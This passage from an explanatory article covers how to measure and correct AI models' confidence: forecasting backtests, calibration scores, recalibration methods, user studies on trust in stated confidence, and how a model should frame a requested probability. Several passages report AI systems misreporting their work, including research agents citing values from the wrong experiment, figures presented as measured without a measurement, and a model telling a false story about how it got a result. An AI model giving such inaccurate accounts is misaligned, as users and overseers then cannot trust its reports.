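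The systems' probabilities had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with the bookmakers' odds, and no system had a better Brier score than the bookmakers. A system that can look up well-calibrated odds can be well calibrated by copying them. Such a test measures the model together with its sources, and provides little evidence about whether the model could judge its own uncertainty without them.

#### Backtests

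Live tests are slow, so researchers also use *backtests*, which consist of questions about past events that came after the model's training data ended. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) posed 287 questions as of July 1, 2026, and let models search only material from before that date. GPT-6 Astra had an ECE of 0.058 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 0.110, though their accuracy was similar. A perfectly calibrated forecaster whose probabilities were evenly spread over the ten groups would have an average ECE of about 0.06 on 287 questions. Astra's result is therefore consistent with perfect calibration, but noise is unlikely to explain Opus 5.5's.

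Two details weaken the comparison. Each model's score covers only the questions it answered, and Astra declined some political ones. The question writers could also see some of the outcomes. Leakage through the search tool seems to have been minor, because searching an archive of only pages saved before July 1 gave models about four fifths of the benefit of unrestricted search.

A backtest works only if the model's training data end before the events it is asked to predict. Li and colleagues classed markets as safe if they settled on or after June 30, 2025, and based that date on the earliest training cutoff among their four Claude models. They should have used the latest cutoff, because their table lists later cutoffs for the other three models, including one in January 2026, and those models may have seen some of the outcomes.

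Asking a model for its training cutoff is unreliable. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) estimated the cutoffs of three models by asking about events with known dates and finding the last month they got right. Two of the models named cutoffs that were months off, and the third never answered. For Claude Opus 5, whose official cutoff was close to the test dates, the company ran several more checks. It asked about five hard-to-guess events of May 2026, including the Kentucky Derby, and the model got none right. Opus 5 also made fewer near-certain forecasts than most of its rivals, whereas a model that knew the outcomes should make more. These results are evidence against leakage but cannot rule it out.

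In an earlier backtest with 1,417 questions, FutureSearch split each Brier score into its parts. The last column, which it calls refinement, corresponds to resolution, so higher is better.

| Forecasting agent | Brier score | Calibration term | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch's combined agent | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.081 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.130 | 0.005 | 0.075 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.141 | 0.012 | 0.069 |
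| GPT-5.4 | 0.152 | 0.010 | 0.056 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.003 | 0.039 |

The calibration term is a squared error, so 0.012 means a typical gap of about 11 percentage points between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and 0.003 means about 5. Noise also inflates this term. A formula in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) implies that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score about 0.001 here with ten groups. Grok was among the best calibrated but had the worst Brier score, because its probabilities did least to separate events that happened from events that didn't. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends reporting the Brier score, calibration and the logarithmic score together, because calibration alone can favor a forecaster that always states the base rate.

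Studies of forecasting calibration have reported both overconfidence and underconfidence. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) used 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, and Li and colleagues summarize its result as systematic overconfidence. FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes excessive caution in Claude Opus 4.6 and other agents. The questions, models and search tools all differed, so these studies don't establish that forecasts have become less confident over time.

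#### Comparisons with expert forecasters

The best-known live test, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. This does not prove they are equally accurate, and it does not specifically test calibration. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses statistical extrapolation to cover the time since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to relying on that old baseline, though the company has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

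In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared ForecastBench entrants with the market prices they received alongside the questions. Of 527 entrants, 442 did worse than they would have by repeating the price, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 26 of the 527 would seem to differ from the market at the 5% level even if all of them only matched it.

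Metaculus reports its comparison more informatively, as a difference with an interval. On 99 questions in spring 2026, its team of the ten best bots trailed ten professional forecasters by 1.25 points, with a 95% interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had trailed by 20 points. Readers can see that the bots have improved a great deal and that the professionals may still be better.

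### Checking a figure presented as measured

A claim such as "this ran 37.2% faster" is ambiguous, so the first step is to settle what it means. If the running time fell by 37.2%, a 10-second job now takes 6.3 seconds. If the speed rose by 37.2%, the job takes 7.3 seconds. The claim then needs separate checks of whether a measurement took place and whether it was right.

The log should contain the command, the version of the code, the input, the machine, the time of the run and the raw timings. The timing tool's automatic log is better evidence than a summary by the model. The checker should recalculate the percentage from the raw timings rather than just search the files for "37.2", because the research agents that Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied often took real values from the wrong experiment.

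The next step is to repeat the measurement. Alternating runs of the old and new versions keeps a change in the machine's workload from affecting only one of them. Suppose the old version averages 10.0 seconds over ten runs and the new version averages 6.9 seconds over ten runs, with single runs typically varying by 0.3 seconds. The running time has fallen by 31%, with a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. The true reduction is then probably between about 29% and 33%, so 37.2% was too high for these conditions.

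If a log exists, the original figure may be genuine even when a repeat gives a different result. The first test might have used a smaller input, or the new version might have benefited from files the old version had just loaded into memory. Without a log, a matching repeat confirms the speed but not that the model measured it. The log is the only evidence for measurements that cannot be repeated, such as response times during a particular outage.

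### From test results to a correction

Test results can also help correct the stated numbers. For the earlier model, which was right on 80% of the 60 answers it labeled 95%, the simplest correction is to replace 95% with 80%. This method needs many answers at every stated value. Even if 80 of 100 answers labeled 95% are right, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 87%.

*Temperature scaling* needs less data because it fits only one number, $T$. It changes the odds of being right:

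$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/T}$$

Here $p$ is the stated confidence and $p'$ is the corrected one. The tester chooses the $T$ that gives the best score on answers with known results. In the example, a $T$ of 2 is close to the best choice. It changes odds of 19 to 1 to about 4.4 to 1, so 95% becomes 81%, and ECE falls from 0.09 to 0.03. But 60%, which was correct, becomes 55%, because any $T$ above 1 pulls every value toward 50%.

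Temperature scaling also leaves 100% unchanged, because its odds are infinite. For a model like Gemini 3.1 Pro, which output 100 for more than two thirds of its answers in Dai and Wang's experiment, the method would not change the numbers that most need correcting. A tester can first lower 100% to, say, 99%, but the result then depends on the value chosen.

*Isotonic regression* can handle this case. It finds the corrected values that best fit the results, with the one rule that a higher stated confidence never receives a lower corrected value. Suppose a test has 50 answers at each of four levels:

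| Stated confidence | Observed accuracy | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 62% | 62% |
| 80% | 74% | 72% |
| 90% | 70% | 72% |
| 100% | 84% | 84% |

The answers at 90% were right less often than those at 80%, so the method merges the two groups and assigns both their average accuracy. Because it is so flexible, it fits noise when there are few answers. Neither method can distinguish between answers with the same stated confidence, and both need to be checked on answers not used to fit them.

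#### Agreement across repeated samples

When a model's stated confidences hardly vary, how consistently it answers may be more informative. The tester asks the same question ten times in separate conversations, with random sampling on, and counts how many answers match the most common one. If seven do, the agreement is 70%. This takes ten times as much computation as one answer and is still imprecise, because a model that gives a particular answer 70% of the time will typically give it five to nine times in ten attempts.

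A model's repeated answers can agree and still be wrong. If a smudge makes a 7 look like a 1, the model may misread the invoice total the same way every time. Wang proves that no method can guarantee a good measurement of calibration without using the correct answers. A model could give the same answers with the same confidences and the same agreement on two sets of questions, yet be mostly right on one set and mostly wrong on the other. A method that doesn't use the correct answers must give both sets the same result. The same limit applies to asking a second model to judge the first.

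This describes the worst case. Wang goes too far in concluding that hallucination rates from such methods contain no information, because agreement often rises with accuracy. But the tester has to establish that relationship using questions with known answers. If answers with 70% agreement were right 55% of the time in the test, the tester should report 55%.

### When a correction stops holding

A correction fitted to one mix of cases may not hold for another. Suppose 90% of the company's invoices are typed and the model gets 98% of those right, but only 58% of the handwritten ones. Overall accuracy is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 58% = 94%. If a new supplier raises the handwritten share to 40%, accuracy falls to 82% even though the model has not changed. Ranges produced by conformal prediction can also become unreliable when the mix of cases changes.

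A correction can also fit chance results in a single sample. Adjusting the four World Cup systems to match that tournament would raise most of their probabilities for favorites. The adjusted systems would probably be overconfident in a later tournament with the usual number of upsets.

A new model version, a changed prompt or a different confidence scale requires a new test. For gradual changes, Wang suggests dividing the error a user can tolerate by the rate of drift. If calibration shifts by one percentage point a month and the user can accept three, the test result holds for three months. The company could estimate that rate by having the clerk check a few random invoices every week. If the clerk also notes which ones are handwritten, the company can update the 94% as soon as their share changes, without waiting for errors to accumulate.

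## How people read a model's numbers, and when it should give one

A well-calibrated number helps only if readers understand it and can act on it. Most chatbot answers come without a tested probability, so people judge them by cues such as how confident the wording sounds and how long the explanation is.

### What people infer from an answer's wording

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how well people can judge a model's answers from its explanations. Each of 301 participants in the US saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Participants never saw the models' token probabilities.

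In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations that the models wrote by default. These readers overestimated the accuracy of all three models and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' token probabilities. The token probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were doubtful that the explanations left out.

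Part of the overestimate may come from the choice of questions. The researchers selected them so that the models' confidence would be spread evenly, which made low-confidence answers more common than in the full MMLU test. GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its selected questions right. Someone who knew roughly how often the model is right on the full test would have overestimated its accuracy on these questions. The selection would not explain why people were so bad at telling which answers were wrong.

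In the second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in three lengths. People's confidence rose as the wording became more certain and as the explanations got longer. But long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC on that task was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is A".

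Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to fit the answer's token probability, such as "I am not sure" with a low-probability answer. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and distinguished correct from incorrect answers better for all three models. This was a simulation from existing ratings, and no participant used a model that consistently matched its wording to its confidence. The models are also old, and newer ones may express doubt differently by default.

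Better judgments of the model did not lead to better answers. Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and they chose the model's option 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most of them lacked the knowledge to correct the model, so a warning would have been more useful if they could have looked up the answer.

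Exactness may also affect how people read a model's number. Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer reported in 2014 that people treat a precise estimate as a sign that the person giving it is confident. Researchers could test whether people make the same inference about models, where it is less justified, by showing them identical answers labeled "80%" and "79.6%" and comparing how often they check each.

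### Explanations compared with probabilities

A developer who wants users to catch a model's errors could have the model explain its answer or show how likely the answer is to be right. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared the two on visual puzzles, in which people choose the shape that completes a pattern, and on questions from the law school admission test. The participants were university students, 20 in each group, who earned money for each right answer. Everyone received AI answers, six right and four wrong, to ten questions.

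| Task | What people saw with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Law school questions | Written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Law school questions | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
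| Law school questions | Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |

(The 57.0% follows from the two rates beside it.)

On the visual puzzles, people who saw probabilities recovered from the AI's errors more than twice as often as people who read explanations (30 times out of 80, compared with 13 out of 80). Each group had 20 people, and each person faced four errors. A test across all four groups that had AI help fell just short of significance (p = .055), and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between those groups either.

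Even if the difference is real, the probabilities may not be the cause. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations, while the probabilities came from DCNet, an image network trained on this kind of puzzle, so the two groups were dealing with different models' errors. The display also showed a probability for every answer option, so people who distrusted the AI's choice could see which option it ranked second, which they couldn't learn from a chatbot that reports only "73% sure".

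The order reversed on the law school questions, where people who read ChatGPT-5's explanations did far better than everyone else and were the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. People who saw its probabilities did no better than people who saw only its answer. Cohen and colleagues note that the model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so its probabilities could do little to reveal errors. The paper prints the same test statistic for recovery and accuracy, which suggests a copying mistake, but the difference in accuracy is large.

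One possible reason for the reversal is that some explanations are easier to check than others. A reader can compare a claim about a legal argument with the text, but has to translate a verbal description of a visual pattern back into shapes. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) connects this to a 2023 paper by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who argued that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against what they stand to gain. The experiments by Cohen and colleagues cannot confirm that this caused the reversal, because the model, the task and the quality of the probabilities all changed together.

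Explanations that people can't easily check seem to raise confidence without raising accuracy. In another of the group's experiments, 27 people solved visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation or a heatmap of the image regions that mattered most. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the answer, then slipped to 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed after the answer (from 3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) also found that explanations made people rely more on an AI's recommendations, even when those were wrong.

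### Overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases

Developers can also tell users how often a system is right. Drawing on an experiment with 272 people, *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, September 2026) advises makers of medical software that showing a system's accuracy on similar past cases improves decisions, but showing its overall accuracy does not. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment.

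The participants were ordinary adults, not doctors, and the AI was a conventional classifier, not a language model. They used census data to judge whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year, and learned after each case whether they were right. The AI was right on 32 of the 40.

| What people saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction, and a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
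| Prediction, overall accuracy, and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |
| Prediction, and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. The case-by-case confidence score therefore helped at least as much as accuracy on similar people, a finding the 2026 abstract leaves out.

The contrast with overall accuracy is also weaker than it sounds. People shown the AI's accuracy on similar people scored 1.9 percentage points higher than those shown its overall accuracy, but the standard error of that difference is about 1.7 points, so chance could easily explain it. The overall figure also had little room to help. The people who saw it were right 78% of the time on their own, and "80%" gave them no way to tell which predictions to doubt. They scored almost exactly 80%, the same as if they had followed the AI every time.

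An overall accuracy figure can help more when people expect too much of a model. In an experiment on detecting lies, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*) gave some participants a poor AI adviser without telling them how poor it was. These participants did worse than they would have done alone, but their performance recovered once they learned the adviser's true effectiveness. Knowing their own accuracy may also help people. Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022, *Adapting to the algorithm*) found that people relied on an algorithm more selectively when they could compare its accuracy with their own.

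People can follow case-by-case figures even when the figures are wrong. Behzad and colleagues chose the AI's eight errors so that four came with high confidence and four with low. People who saw the AI's confidence, or its accuracy on similar people, were less likely to follow the low-confidence errors than people who saw only predictions, but more likely to follow the high-confidence ones. The 2026 abstract describes accuracy on similar cases as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The earlier results don't clearly support that, because the group shown accuracy and the group shown confidence did not differ significantly on those errors.

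Calibration matters more when people pay attention to a number. This helps explain the appeal of "right on 82% of similar cases", which gives a confidence level adjusted to match past accuracy and shows where it came from. A language model can honestly report such a figure only if someone has graded its answers on similar cases.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the document as OpenAI's public account of how it wants its models to behave, now organized around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as being "truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about". The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 asks the model to be calibrated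 and open about its confidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue.

Both standards forbid presenting an invented figure as a measurement. When a user asks for a number that the model can only guess at, they leave more room, since a rough estimate labeled as rough and a plain "I don't know" can both be honest. A passage of the Spec that Mowshowitz quotes warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and so undermines that person's agency. Applied to numbers, this favors giving the requested estimate with a warning over withholding it because the user might misread it.

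### Five ways to answer a request for a number

Suppose a programmer gives a model a 40-line function and asks for the chance that the code contains a bug. The model has read the code but not run it, and nobody has recorded how often its judgments of such code are right. It could give its best estimate or a range, describe the likelihood in words, explain what its judgment is based on, or decline to answer.

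The best argument for giving an estimate is that the programmer has to decide whether to review the code even without one. Say a review takes one hour and finds any bug, while a bug that reaches users takes ten hours to deal with. If the chance of a bug is $p$, skipping the review leads to $10p$ hours of work on average, so a review saves time when $p$ is above 10%. Now suppose half of the programmer's functions have a 4% chance of containing a bug, the other half have a 30% chance, and the model can distinguish the two groups.

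| What the model states | What the programmer does | Average cost per function |
|---|---|---|
| No number | Reviews everything | 1.0 hour |
| 4% or 30% | Reviews only the functions at 30% | 0.7 hours |
| 1% or 8% | Reviews nothing | 1.7 hours |

A model that withholds its numbers wastes 0.3 hours per function, because it has information that the programmer lacks. Giving numbers that are much too low does more harm than giving none. But a programmer who keeps records will eventually learn that "8%" means 30% and get the full benefit, which is impossible if the model never gives a number.

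But many users ask once and keep no records, so they get the uncorrected number. For code, that number may be badly off. In a study by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex agents gave estimates for finished patches that implied a 27% chance of failure, when the true rate was 65%. A user who trusted such estimates would skip many reviews worth doing.

*A range*, such as "between 5% and 40%", indicates how far the estimate might move with more information, which is useful when the programmer can get more. If the whole range lies above 10%, she should review the function now. If it straddles 10%, she might run some tests first. But a range of probabilities for one function is hard to check, since the function either has a bug or it doesn't. Ranges work better for quantities that will have a definite value, such as how many tests will fail or how long the fix will take, though models usually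 make these ranges too narrow as well.

Words such as "probably fine, but worth checking" don't suggest that the model has measured anything. They may also lose little information. If a model can only separate safe-looking functions from risky-looking ones, two phrases are enough to report everything it can distinguish. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment responded in the right direction to three simple phrases. Behzad and colleagues cite research suggesting that people often struggle with probabilities and that other ways of expressing uncertainty can help them decide when to trust a system. But "probably fine" has no fixed meaning. One programmer may read it as a 5% chance of a bug and another as 25%, which in this example leads to opposite decisions. A phrase is also much harder to score afterwards than a number.

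*Stating the provenance* means saying, for instance, that the model has read the function but not run it. This directly corrects the mistaken inference that an exact figure was measured, and it helps the programmer decide what to do next. The model can add it in one clause to any of the other answers. By itself, it gives no estimate of how likely a bug is. The statement may also be false, like o3's story about the laptop, so the programmer should check it against a log.

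*Declining* to give a number makes the most sense when the question has no definite meaning or the model has nothing to base an estimate on. "Bug" could mean a crash, a wrong result on some rare input or an outdated comment, and each has a different probability. The probability also depends on the size of the code. If every 40-line piece of a 2,000-line program independently has a 5% chance of a bug, the chance of at least one somewhere is $1-0.95^{50}$, or about 92%, which is almost useless to the programmer. Someone may also copy a number into a report without its caveats, and readers then can't tell whether it came from a guess or a test.

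But if the model refuses to give an estimate, the programmer will still need one and will make her own, perhaps with less information. She may even take the refusal as a sign that nothing is wrong. For an ordinary function, it would usually be better for the model to ask what she means by a bug than to refuse.

The most useful reply combines several of these. The model could say that the function has roughly a one in five chance of giving a wrong result on some valid input, that this estimate comes from reading the code, and that the main risk is an empty list on line 12. Naming the line gives the programmer something to check, like the explanations that helped people with the law school questions. "One in five" is also less likely than "19.4%" to look like a test result.

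The estimate can then change with the evidence. Suppose the programmer's tests catch 70% of bugs in such code and raise no false alarms, and the function passes them all. If the original 20% was right, the chance that a bug remains is

$$\frac{0.2\times 0.3}{0.2\times 0.3+0.8}\approx 0.07$$

That is below the 10% at which a review is worthwhile, so she can skip it. If the true chance was 40% instead of the model's lower estimate, the same calculation gives about 17%, and she should still review the function.
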